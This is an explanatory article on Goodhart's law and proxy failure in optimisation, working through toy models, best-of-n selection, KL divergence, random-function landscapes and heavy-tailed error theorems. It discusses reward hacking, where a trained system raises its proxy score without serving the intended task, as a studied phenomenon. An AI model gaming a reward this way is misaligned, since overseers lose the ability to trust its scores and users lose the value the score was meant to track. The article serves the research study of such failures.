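# Test environments for the failure of proxy metrics

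## What a test environment for proxy failure contains

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it to guide their actions. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 for monetary policy. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

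Goodhart's law, as a proverb, can't be used to predict when optimising a measure will start to harm the goal behind it, or how bad the harm will get. Schools still use exams and hospitals still use blood tests, often with good results. Finding out when the harm starts requires measuring the goal itself, which is usually hard outside the laboratory. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of the problem gives the example of a chatbot's helpfulness. People have to check each reply with care, so the company trains a reward model to predict their judgements and optimises replies according to its predictions. Researchers who want to study the failure build small artificial worlds in which they know both the measure and the goal.

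### The parts

A test environment for proxy failure needs a set of options, such as answers to a question, settings of a machine or policies for a simulated robot. Each option has two scores. The *true objective* is the quantity we want to be high, which the experimenter knows but the optimiser does not. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the optimiser raises instead. The environment also needs a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probability of each option before any optimisation. A reported correlation between the proxy and the true objective holds over this distribution and may not hold elsewhere. Finally, the environment needs an optimiser, which is a procedure that finds options with high proxy scores, and a measure of *optimisation pressure*, which is how far the optimiser has moved from the baseline distribution towards high proxy scores.

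*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, here labelled A, B and C. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable to the user.

| Answer | Baseline probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
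| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans builds the proxy as a weighted sum of the true value (60%) and a spurious feature (40%), which raters reward although it does nothing to make an answer acceptable. The spurious feature scores 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C.

Over the baseline distribution, the expected true value is 0.743, and the proxy's correlation with the true value is about 0.88. Anyone who checked the proxy on a few dozen ordinary answers would probably be satisfied, since C turns up once in fifty draws. But the correlation depends heavily on which answers are included. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this by recomputing the correlation among only the top-scoring fraction of options. In Gans's example, the top 51% by proxy score consists of A and C alone, and the one with the higher score has the lower true value, so the correlation between score and value is −1.

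### Best-of-n and its distance from the baseline

The simplest optimiser is *best-of-n*, which draws n options from the baseline distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It is crude, but engineers use it. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

Its other attraction is that one can calculate what it does. Best-of-n returns B only if all n draws are B, which has probability 0.49^n. It returns C whenever C appears at all, with probability 1 − 0.98^n. A takes the rest, 0.98^n − 0.49^n. This is the general rule that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove for any finite set of options without ties: take the probability that one draw scores no higher than the option, raise it to the power n, and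 subtract the same expression for a draw that scores strictly lower. Multiplying by the true values gives

expected true value = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n.

The best-of-n figures in the next table are calculated from Gans's numbers. They are not results from his paper, because he optimises by a different method. The last two columns give the distance from the baseline, explained below.

| n | Probability of C | Expected proxy | Expected true value | KL, exact | KL, by formula |
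|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 2.45 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.86 | 4.55 |

The proxy rises throughout the table, while the true value rises to a peak at n = 4 and then falls towards 0.4, the value of C, the worst answer. This happens because two probabilities shrink at different rates. The probability of ending up with B, given by the 0.49^n term, becomes negligible after a few draws. The probability that C has not yet appeared, given by the 0.98^n term, shrinks by only 2% with each draw. At first, extra draws mostly help the optimiser choose A over B, which raises the true value. After that, they only make it more likely to find C.

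Comparing best-of-n with other optimisers requires a measure of optimisation pressure that does not depend on n. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the options the optimiser now produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each option's new probability to its baseline probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI illustrates KL with a procedure that draws options until one falls in a chosen subset, then keeps that one. The KL is then minus the logarithm of the subset's baseline probability, so accepting only the top 1% gives a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

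For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each option can be represented by its proxy rank u, which runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best and is uniform under the baseline distribution. The largest of n uniform draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the largest of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.17 nats, the same KL as drawing at random from the top 4.2% of the baseline.

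The derivation assumes that no single option has an appreciable probability. Many papers have used the formula as if it were always exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes. The optimiser can at most always choose the better one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula also fails for Gans's three answers, where always choosing C gives a KL of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, from the baseline, and the formula already exceeds that at n = 256. For long texts, where every particular answer is very rare, the formula is close as long as n² times the probability of the likeliest answer stays far below 1. In a toy world with a few options, the formula can be badly wrong, and the exact KL is easy to calculate.

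Best-of-n is suitable only for light optimisation pressure, because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In OpenAI's work on summarisation and similar tasks, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

Equal distances can still have different effects. Gans's own optimiser multiplies each baseline probability by exp(proxy/λ) and rescales, with a smaller λ meaning more pressure. This is the idealised form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the baseline. As λ shrinks, it also ends at C, with a value of 0.4. But best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while exponential reweighting depends on their size. Raising C's score from 0.64 to 6.4 changes nothing in the best-of-n column of true values, but under reweighting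 with λ = 1 it lowers the expected true value from 0.75 to 0.44. So a result about one optimiser may not hold for another, even in the same world with the same options.

### Shortfall, downturn and net harm

People who argue about whether a toy model "shows Goodhart's law" often have different outcomes in mind, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

A *shortfall* occurs when the option with the best proxy score is worse than the truly best option, but more optimisation still helps on average. For example, suppose the proxy is the true objective plus independent noise, and the objective and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. Picking the best of n options by proxy then yields, on average, about 71% of the gain from picking by the true objective, whatever n is. This shortfall is no reason to draw fewer samples, because the average gain still grows with n.

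A *downturn* means the true objective rises at first and then falls as optimisation pressure grows. In Gans's example, the fall begins after n = 4. *Net harm* means the true objective ends lower than it was before any optimisation. This first happens in the example at n = 19, where the expected true value falls to 0.741.

From n = 5 to n = 18, then, the optimiser has gone too far but is still better than no optimiser. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition. The usual term in machine learning is *reward hacking*, which means that a trained system raises its score in ways that do not serve the task the score was meant to measure, but formal definitions of it differ. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define it as a downturn, in which the true reward is lower beyond some threshold than at the threshold while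 the proxy keeps rising. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead uses a definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, that requires net harm, in which the true reward falls below that of the reference policy, the system's behaviour before optimisation. At n = 16 the three-answer model meets only the first definition.

Neither outcome implies the other. Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that the curve of true reward can take: steady improvement, rise then fall, fall then rise, and decline from the first step. The last is net harm without a downturn, because the true reward never rises. A downturn is a reason to stop earlier, while a shortfall is at most a reason to look for a better proxy. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure for finding the peak, which needs some measurements of the true reward.

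El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong version, under which it is harmful. In one of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal rises and then levels off below its maximum, but never falls. In their analysis, which version applies depends on how likely extreme errors are. The dangerous errors are heavy-tailed ones, which take extreme values far more often than normally distributed errors do.

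*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) refines this into four grades according to what happens in the limit of extreme selection. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top options but the goal still reaches its maximum, so a vanishing correlation doesn't prove damage. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. None of the grades compares the result with the baseline, so a weak case can include net harm. Gans's example is strong by this definition because C is the worst answer. If C's true value were 0.65 instead of 0.4, the example would be weak because B would be worse than C, but heavy optimisation would still lower the true value from 0.748 to 0.65.

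### Four mechanisms

The outcomes describe what happens to the true objective. Why it happens is a separate matter, and here most writers start from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. The top scorer in an exam is probably able and probably also had a lucky day.
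- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- Causal: acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure of learning and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. In the (possibly legendary) story from colonial India, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

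Manheim and Garrabrant describe all the variants as cases where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which groups shortfalls with net harm. This grouping is awkward for the regressional variant. If the noise is well behaved, the highest-scoring option is still the best bet on the evidence, and the proxy is about as good a guide at the top of the range as in the middle. It is therefore debatable whether the proxy has ceased to be a good measure in Strathern's sense.

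The design of a test environment determines which variants of proxy failure it can produce. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection among existing options, so best-of-n on a fixed distribution can produce both. It cannot produce a causal failure, because selecting an option does not change how the proxy and goal are connected. A causal failure requires an optimiser that can set variables in a system of causes and effects, and an adversarial failure requires a second agent. An environment without these parts will not show the corresponding failures however long it runs, so their absence is not evidence that real proxies are safe from them.

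Gans's example is extremal. In the common answers, A and B, a higher score goes with a higher value, but the optimiser leaves them for a rare answer, C, where the pattern breaks. Gans created the break by giving C both the lowest true value and the highest spurious score, and a small change undoes the result. If C's spurious score is lowered from 1.0 to 0.9, its proxy score drops to 0.60, just under A's. Best-of-n then improves with every extra draw and approaches 0.9, the best value available. The example proves that a proxy with a correlation of 0.88 *can* lead to net harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would, because Gans deliberately placed the bad answer at the top of the ranking for illustration. Any larger environment, with thousands of options or a simulated city in place of three answers, should also be checked for whether the failure arose from the environment's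 structure or somebody put it in by hand.

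## Random functions in many dimensions

An experimenter can draw the true objective V and the proxy U at random from a family of functions and check how optimisation usually turns out, rather than placing a bad option by hand as Gans did. Each option is a point with many coordinates, such as the settings of a machine, and V and U each give every point a value.

Scott Garrabrant, who drew up the four variants of Goodhart's law with David Manheim, proposed an experiment of this kind in 2019.

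### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant had been picturing optimisation as best-of-n, but he doubted that this was a good picture. Most practical optimisers search locally, starting at some point and improving it in small steps. Gradient ascent, the most common method, computes the slope of the proxy at the current point and moves uphill.

Garrabrant's example was the design of a rocket. In one procedure, an AI system optimises designs for a written specification, and people look through samples of its output until they find one they approve of. In the other, the system also has an accurate model of a person and optimises its designs for that person's predicted approval. He was more worried about the second procedure. He guessed that human approval is a good guide to value when people choose among sampled designs, even very many, but a bad guide when local search has shaped the designs to win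 approval. He based this partly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained classifier go wrong.

The two methods are hard to compare fairly because local search usually reaches higher proxy scores than sampling, and any extra damage might come from the higher scores alone. Garrabrant therefore proposed comparing them at equal proxy scores. The experimenter draws one set of points from the baseline distribution, then draws a second set the same way and moves each of its points uphill on U. The experimenter keeps only the points from each set whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band, and compares the two sets' average true values. If the points that weren't moved have the higher average, gradient ascent harms the true objective in a way that the proxy score doesn't account for.

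Garrabrant expected the answer to depend heavily on how the experimenter generates V and U. He wanted to know which of these choices matter and why.

### When the error resembles the goal

We can work out the answer exactly for Gaussian random functions, whose values at any collection of points are jointly normal. If every value has mean 0 and variance 1, we only need to specify the covariance R(x, y) between the values at each pair of points x and y. In a smooth function, neighbouring points have nearly the same value, so the covariance between those values is close to 1.

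Let V and W be two independent draws from the same family, and build the proxy as

U = ρV + √(1−ρ²) W,

with ρ between 0 and 1. W is the error. At every point, U has variance 1 and its correlation with V is ρ. Now define another mixture of the same two functions,

W′ = √(1−ρ²) V − ρW.

The covariance between U(x) and W′(y) is ρ√(1−ρ²) R(x, y) − ρ√(1−ρ²) R(x, y), which is zero for every pair of points. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so W′ is independent of the whole function U. Solving the two equations for V gives

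V = ρU + √(1−ρ²) W′.

An optimiser that has access only to U gets no information about W′, even if it can evaluate U anywhere, compute its gradient and use random numbers. W′ therefore still has mean 0 and variance 1 at whichever point the optimiser picks, so the true value there is on average ρ times the proxy score, with a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²). In this family, the answer to Garrabrant's question is that gradient ascent, random sampling and any other method that uses only U give the same distribution of true values at equal proxy scores.

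The decomposition comes from *Chaos, Concentration, and Multiple Valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008), a mathematical paper on how the maximum of a random function moves when the function changes slightly. Chatterjee does not discuss proxies, and the application to Goodhart's law is not his.

With a million independent points and ρ = 0.5, the best proxy score is about 4.86 on average, so the expected true value of the chosen point is about 2.43. The best true value among the million points also averages about 4.86, so the optimiser gets half of what was available. This is a shortfall, as in the earlier example of normally distributed noise, but there is no downturn, because the expected true value rises in proportion to the expected proxy score as the sample grows. The chosen point has a below-average true value only about 0.3% of the time.

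*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". In the Gaussian family, using Bayes means multiplying every proxy score by ρ. This corrects the buyer's forecast for the best-looking machine from 4.86 to 2.43, but it doesn't change the ranking of the machines, so the choice doesn't improve. As *Embedded Agency* notes, the chooser still has only the information in the proxy.

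Search methods can differ a great deal in the proxy score they reach, particularly in many dimensions. Auffinger, Montanari and Subag (2022), in *Optimization of random high-dimensional functions*, survey what mathematicians know about the peaks of such functions. One of their cases is a random cubic function of N coordinates. It adds up all products of three coordinates, each with its own normally distributed coefficient, and the options are the points on a sphere. The formulas in the survey give the following picture for N = 1,000, to leading order:

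- The function has roughly half a million local peaks.
- Nearly all of them are about 52 standard deviations above the average value, and their heights differ by less than 2%.
- The best of a million random points is only 4.86 standard deviations above the average.

If the error is another random cubic of the same kind and ρ = 0.5, gradient ascent to a local peak of the proxy gives an expected true value of about 26 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for the million samples, so stronger optimisation of the proxy is better here.

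The example also shows why comparing methods at equal scores is difficult in practice. No feasible number of random samples reaches the final scores of gradient ascent, so the two sets of scores don't overlap. The experiment needs few dimensions or a very weak ascent.

### Distant peaks of nearly equal height

When ρ is close to 1, U is a slightly altered version of V. Chatterjee proves that for many Gaussian functions, even a slight change can move the highest point to a place where the function's value is almost uncorrelated with its value at the old highest point. He calls this property chaos.

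The new maximum is nevertheless nearly optimal under the old function. Let m be the average height of the maximum and σ² the largest variance at any point. Chatterjee shows that V's value at the maximum of U is close to ρm. For any covariances, the probability that this value differs from ρm by x or more is at most 4 exp(−x²/4σ²).

Chatterjee derives the movement of the maximum from an identity for the variance of its height. This variance equals the average covariance between the old and the new maximum, when the amount of change is drawn from a particular distribution. If the highest point is always in the same small region, its height varies from draw to draw about as much as the value at any single point. If the highest point could be any of many unrelated points, the maximum height varies little, because when some of these points have low values, others have high ones. A small change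 to the function is then enough to make a different point the highest. Chatterjee proves that chaos is equivalent to the maximum height varying much less than the value at a single point.

The size of the effect is easiest to see when all n options have independent values. One of his inequalities then implies that the option with the best proxy score is also the truly best one with probability at most

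n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

The table applies this to a million options and to 2^1000 options, the number of ways to set a thousand on-off switches. Its figures are calculated from the inequality and do not appear in the paper.

| ρ | Expected true value, as a share of the best available | Chance of choosing the best option, among a million | Chance of choosing the best option, among 2^1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
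| 0.99 | 99% | at most 93% | at most 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | at most 48% | below 10^−15 |
| 0.5 | 50% | at most 1% | below 10^−100 |

With a thousand switches and a correlation of 0.99, the optimiser almost never finds the best setting, but on average it loses only 1% of the value. An optimised design can therefore look completely different from the ideal one without being much worse. Anyone who judges a proxy by how closely the chosen option resembles the ideal would wrongly conclude that this proxy is bad.

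If a slight change to the function moves the maximum far away, and the new point was already nearly optimal before the change, then the original function had at least two high peaks far apart. Repeating the argument with further slight changes reveals more peaks. Chatterjee proves this for functions whose covariances are never negative.

He applies the theorem to the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced as a model of evolution. A genome has N genes arranged in a circle, and each gene has two possible forms. Each gene contributes a random amount to fitness, and that amount depends on the gene's own form and the forms of the next K genes. The genome's fitness is the sum of these contributions. With K = 0, one form of each gene is better regardless of the other genes, so the landscape has a single peak. With K = N − 1, changing any gene changes every contribution, and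 the fitnesses of different genomes are independent. For any K, the average fitness of the best genome lies between 0.56N and 1.18N, while a typical genome differs from the mean by about √N.

The NK landscape is a convenient test environment because K controls how rugged it is. If the true objective and the error are independent NK landscapes with the same N and K, the earlier derivation applies, and the true value is on average ρ times the proxy score. Ruggedness alone therefore produces no downturn. It makes the highest peak harder to find, but it doesn't make the proxy score less reliable at the peaks a search finds.

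Chatterjee proves that when N and K are both large, the landscape has many nearly optimal genomes that differ drastically from each other. For a chosen number a, with a probability that approaches 1 as a grows, at least a^(1/12) genomes come within aN/K of the maximum fitness, and any two of them match on less than a fraction a^(−1/4) of their blocks of K + 1 neighbouring genes. To guarantee ten such genomes, a must exceed 9^12, or about 280 billion, so being within aN/K of the maximum means little unless K is far larger still. Chatterjee writes that the theorem in its present form has no relevance for realistic values of N and K, though he believes it can be improved.

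He gives the same kind of warning about another example, in which every point of a grid has a random number and the best path is the one with the highest total among paths of n points that move only right or up. He proves that after a slight change to the numbers, the new best path shares at most a constant times n/√(log n) of its points with the old one. This establishes the effect in principle, but he says that the factor √(log n) grows too slowly to matter in practice. It is only 7.4 when n is Avogadro's number, about 6 × 10^23. Some of his other examples have stronger guarantees. For the direction that maximises a random quadratic function of n complex coordinates, the bound on the overlap shrinks with the cube root of n.

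These are upper bounds, so the maximum may move much farther than Chatterjee proves. But the theorems don't guarantee the effect in a simulation of ordinary size, so an experimenter who wants to show it there has to measure it.

### Errors that are rougher or uneven

The Gaussian derivation depends on V and W having the same covariances. If the error rises and falls over shorter distances than the goal does, the shape of the proxy around a point helps indicate how much of the score is error. A sharp peak in U is then probably mostly error, and a broad one mostly goal.

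A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let U = V + W, where V and W are independent Gaussian functions with variance 1. The covariance between two values of V a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). W has the same form but changes ten times as fast, with covariance exp(−d²/0.02). For a point where U has curvature U″ (its second derivative, which is negative at a peak), the standard formula for normal variables gives

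expected V = 0.600 U + 0.00199 U″.

A randomly sampled point with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.50, half of the total. A randomly chosen local peak of the same height has an expected true value of only 1.25, because peaks have stronger negative curvature than ordinary points. If V is instead the rough function and W the smooth one, the peak's expected true value is 1.75. If both are equally rough, it is 1.50, the same as for an ordinary point.

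Garrabrant's comparison can favour either method, depending on which of the two functions is rougher. The calculation idealises gradient ascent by treating it as equally likely to end on any peak. It is actually more likely to end on a peak with a wide base, because more starting points lead there.

John Maxwell made the same point informally in reply to Garrabrant. He noted that the error can't be independent noise at every point, as in an ordinary regression, because gradient ascent needs a slope to follow, so the error must have a slope too. The slope of U is the slope of V plus the slope of W, and gradient ascent mostly follows whichever is steeper. If the error consists of narrow spikes with broad bases, gradient ascent will climb them, while random sampling will rarely land near their tops. Many of the high scores in the gradient group will then be false successes.

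Maxwell did not conclude that one should optimise the proxy less, because the slopes of U and V remain positively correlated even where the error is steeper than the goal, as long as the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated. He pictured V as a tilted plane with the spikes of W standing on it. A search that starts between two spikes is more likely to climb the one that stands higher up the plane. The highest-scoring points will tend to be both on a spike and high on the plane. He therefore expected the gradient group to do better if one compared the best few points from each group, without restricting both to the same band of scores.

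A short argument supports him for the overall maximum. Let x be the point where V + W is highest and y the point where W alone is highest. Then V(x) + W(x) is at least V(y) + W(y), and W(x) is at most W(y), so V(x) is at least V(y). Suppose the error is independent of the goal and every point has the same expected true value in advance. Then y is picked without regard to V, so the expected V(y) is just the average. Under these conditions, choosing the best proxy score can never cause net harm on average, however rough or large the error is.

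Downturns are still possible because Maxwell's advice to maximise the proxy assumes that the error is roughly the same size everywhere, and he warned that this assumption often fails in machine learning. A trained model is likely to make larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so the points with the highest scores may lie far from that data and owe their scores mainly to error.

Suppose that the true value V has standard deviation 1 for all options. The proxy's error has standard deviation 0.5 for the 99% of options that resemble the training data (the familiar options) and 3 for the other 1%. All the distributions are normal. An option's expected true value is then 0.8 times its proxy score if it is familiar and 0.1 times its score if it is unfamiliar. Best-of-100 has an expected true value of about 1.9, since the winner is usually a familiar option. Best-of-10,000 draws about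 a hundred unfamiliar options, one of which almost always wins, so the expected true value drops to about 0.8. This is a downturn but not net harm, because 0.8 is still above the average option's true value of 0.

In this example, Bayes helps a chooser who knows the two error sizes. The chooser can multiply each score by 0.8 or 0.1 before ranking, and will then usually pick a familiar option. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. For familiar options, the chooser interpolates and knows the size of the error from experience. Far from the data, the chooser has to extrapolate and may not know that the errors are six times as large.

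With a million draws, the expected true value recovers to about 1.2. Once nearly all the top scorers are unfamiliar options, further draws raise it again, though slowly. This recovery depends on the normal distribution rarely producing extreme values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises limiting optimisation where the error is heavy-tailed.

### A trial with neural networks

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote code for Garrabrant's experiment during a workshop, and Hubinger posted the results as an answer to the question. Both functions were small neural networks with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten units each.

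Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen used a network as the true objective. They found that networks with random weights were all very smooth and similar, so the proxy learned them too easily. To make the true objective more variable, they trained its network on 1,023 random data points for 5,000 steps. For the proxy, they trained a second network of the same design to match the true objective at 50 random points, for 1,000 steps.

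They then drew a million random starting points and made a second version of each by moving it uphill on the proxy for 50 steps. They sorted both sets into proxy-score bands 0.01 wide and compared the two sets' average true values within each band. They repeated the procedure ten times with new networks and averaged the results.

At equal proxy scores, the points from gradient ascent had fairly consistently lower true values than the random points. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then fitted the proxy to the true objective's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. This time the points from gradient ascent did better than the random ones.

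They also checked whether one set of points tended to lie higher within each band, which would bias the comparison if the bands were wide. The average proxy scores differed by at most 0.01. In a second check, they replaced gradient ascent with best-of-100, which gave the same result as single random draws. This should happen in any environment, because a best-of-100 winner with a given score is a random point that happened to have that score. Unlike gradient ascent, best-of-n does not depend on the landscape around a point.

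We would expect this reversal if the roughness of the error determines the outcome. A box with ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, so 50 points leave most of it unexplored. Training on values fixes the proxy's height at those points but not its slopes, which gradient ascent follows. Training on slopes makes the error flatter, at least near the sampled points, so the ascent follows the true objective more closely. However, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen didn't measure the roughness of the errors, and the proxy trained on slopes also had more data. Each point supplies ten slopes but only one value, so that proxy learned from 500 numbers and the other from 50. A cleaner test would give both proxies the same amount of information.

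Neither result demonstrates a downturn, because the experiment compares two ways of reaching the same proxy score and doesn't follow either one to higher scores. In the one-dimensional example with the rough error, peaks with a proxy score of 3 have an expected true value of 1.25, compared with 1.50 for random points with that score. But peaks with a score of 4 have an expected true value of 1.79. Gradient ascent is the worse method at each score, but climbing higher still raises the expected true value. A test for a downturn would plot the average true value against the number of gradient steps and check whether the curve ever falls. The same networks could be used for this, since the experimenter can evaluate the true objective at every step.

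The experiment does show that best-of-n can be a misleading substitute for local search. If a team tests a proxy by sampling and then optimises it by gradient ascent, the true value at a given proxy score may be lower or higher than it was in the test. The size of the gap in these small networks is weak evidence of its size in larger ones, because it depends on how the proxy's errors vary across inputs, which depends on the training.

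David Manheim tried a similar approach, using polynomials with random coefficients instead of neural networks. He considered it fairly useless, but said he might think so only because he had not pursued it for long. For some versions of the polynomial experiment, the answer is known in advance. If the goal is a polynomial with normally distributed coefficients and the error is an independent polynomial of the same kind, both are Gaussian random functions with the same covariances. The true value is then on average a fixed multiple of the proxy score for every search method, and a simulation can only confirm this. This holds even though polynomials take much larger values at the edges of their range, because the goal and the error grow together there.

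An experimenter who wants random functions to produce a downturn therefore has to make the error differ from the goal, for example in how large the error is far from the data. That choice largely determines the result, much as Gans's placement of the third answer did. Another participant in the discussion thought random functions were the wrong setting for realistic failures and proposed causal networks instead.

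## Random errors and the shape of their tails

Best-of-n does not depend on the landscape around a point, so we can study it by giving each option only two random numbers, a true value V and an error X, with the proxy U = V + X. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa analysed this model in their 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. They assume that V and X are independent, and they treat optimisation as conditioning, where the optimiser picks at random among the options whose proxy score is at least a threshold t. A higher t means more optimisation pressure.

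If V and X are both normal, the expected true value keeps rising with the proxy score, as it did for Gaussian random functions. Thomas and Kwa showed that other error distributions can give the opposite result.

### One goal and three errors

V is standard normal, so the average option has a true value of 0. The table gives the expected true value of the options that pass the threshold, for three kinds of error. The first is standard normal. The second is exponential, and exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The third has a Pareto distribution of index 2, and exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. We calculated these figures ourselves from the model.

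| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

An option with true value v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the baseline probability of each v by the probability of such an error. At a threshold of 10, an option with true value 1 needs an error of at least 9, while an option with true value 0 needs at least 10. Under normal error, the first is almost 15,000 times as likely to pass as the second. Under exponential error, it is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and this ratio is the same at every threshold, so the expected true value levels off at 1. Under Pareto error, the ratio is only (10/9)² ≈ 1.23 and approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so selection hardly distinguishes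 good options from average ones.

The last column follows from a short approximation. For large t, the Pareto probability of passing is proportional to 1 + 2v/t, so the expected true value is about 2/t times the average of V². That average is 1, so at t = 10 the approximation gives 0.2, compared with the exact 0.21.

The rows compare results at equal thresholds, but these involve very different amounts of selection. A sum above 10 occurs about once in a hundred options under Pareto error but once in 1.3 trillion under normal error. If the optimiser keeps the top 1% in each case, the expected true values are about 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The order is the same, but the gaps are smaller.

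Under Pareto error, the expected true value peaks at about 0.84 near a threshold of 3, where 17% of the options pass. At higher thresholds it falls back towards 0. This downturn doesn't amount to net harm because, as with random functions, an error that is independent of the goal can't cause net harm on average. Here that holds because an option with a higher V is never less likely to pass.

A reader of the post objected to calling this outcome "catastrophic", since it is no worse than the starting point. The authors replied that they meant it in the sense of "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while it learns another. They added that a company gains nothing from alignment training if the model ends up no better aligned than before.

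### The theorem and its proof

Thomas and Kwa later published their proofs with a third author, in a paper that also covers KL penalties: Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected true value returns to its baseline average as t grows if V and X are independent and three conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one extreme error is usually responsible.
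- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some power p above 1, t^p times the probability that V exceeds t, divided by the probability that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a cut-off h that grows slowly with t. If V is below −h, the error has to exceed t + h, and both events are rare. If V lies between −h and h, the tail of X is so flat that all these values are almost equally likely to pass. If V lies between h and t − h, V and the error must both be fairly large, which is much less likely than one extreme error. If V is above t − h, it makes up nearly the whole sum by itself, and the third condition makes this far rarer than an extreme error. Nearly all the probability therefore ends up in the second range, where selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged.

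They also prove a converse. If the ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, then the expected true value grows without limit for any independent V that has a finite mean and no upper bound. Normal and bounded errors satisfy this condition. When the error is heavy-tailed but V has even heavier tails, the first theorem can be applied with the roles of X and V exchanged, and selection then acts almost entirely on V.

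El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same model, in which the error is independent of the goal, for particular distributions. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises close to 1 as the proxy threshold increases, then falls back to 0.5, its value without optimisation. During the fall, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top options. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a given level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Options with a lower goal need a larger error to pass the threshold, so they tend to pass it by more and get the highest proxy scores.

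From this they derive a warning about selecting too strictly. With a baseline correlation of ρ, choosing a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The warning depends on the goal being bounded. When they also gave the goal a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, selection became harmful only at about one option in four million, so an experimenter who tried a million options would not have seen the harm.

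In their simulations with a log-normal error, the goal rose, fell, and then rose above its first peak. They have no proof of this pattern and warn that the numerical computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies here because a log-normal error is subexponential and their goal is bounded, so the goal must eventually return to 0.5. But the theorem describes only the limit, and the curve can turn more than once before reaching it.

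### Penalties for leaving the baseline

Companies that train language models on human ratings usually train the model to maximize its score from a reward model minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, rather than selecting by a threshold. The penalty is supposed to keep the model among texts where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this if the reward has a heavy tail. In that case, for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, there is a policy that beats the target and stays within the limit.

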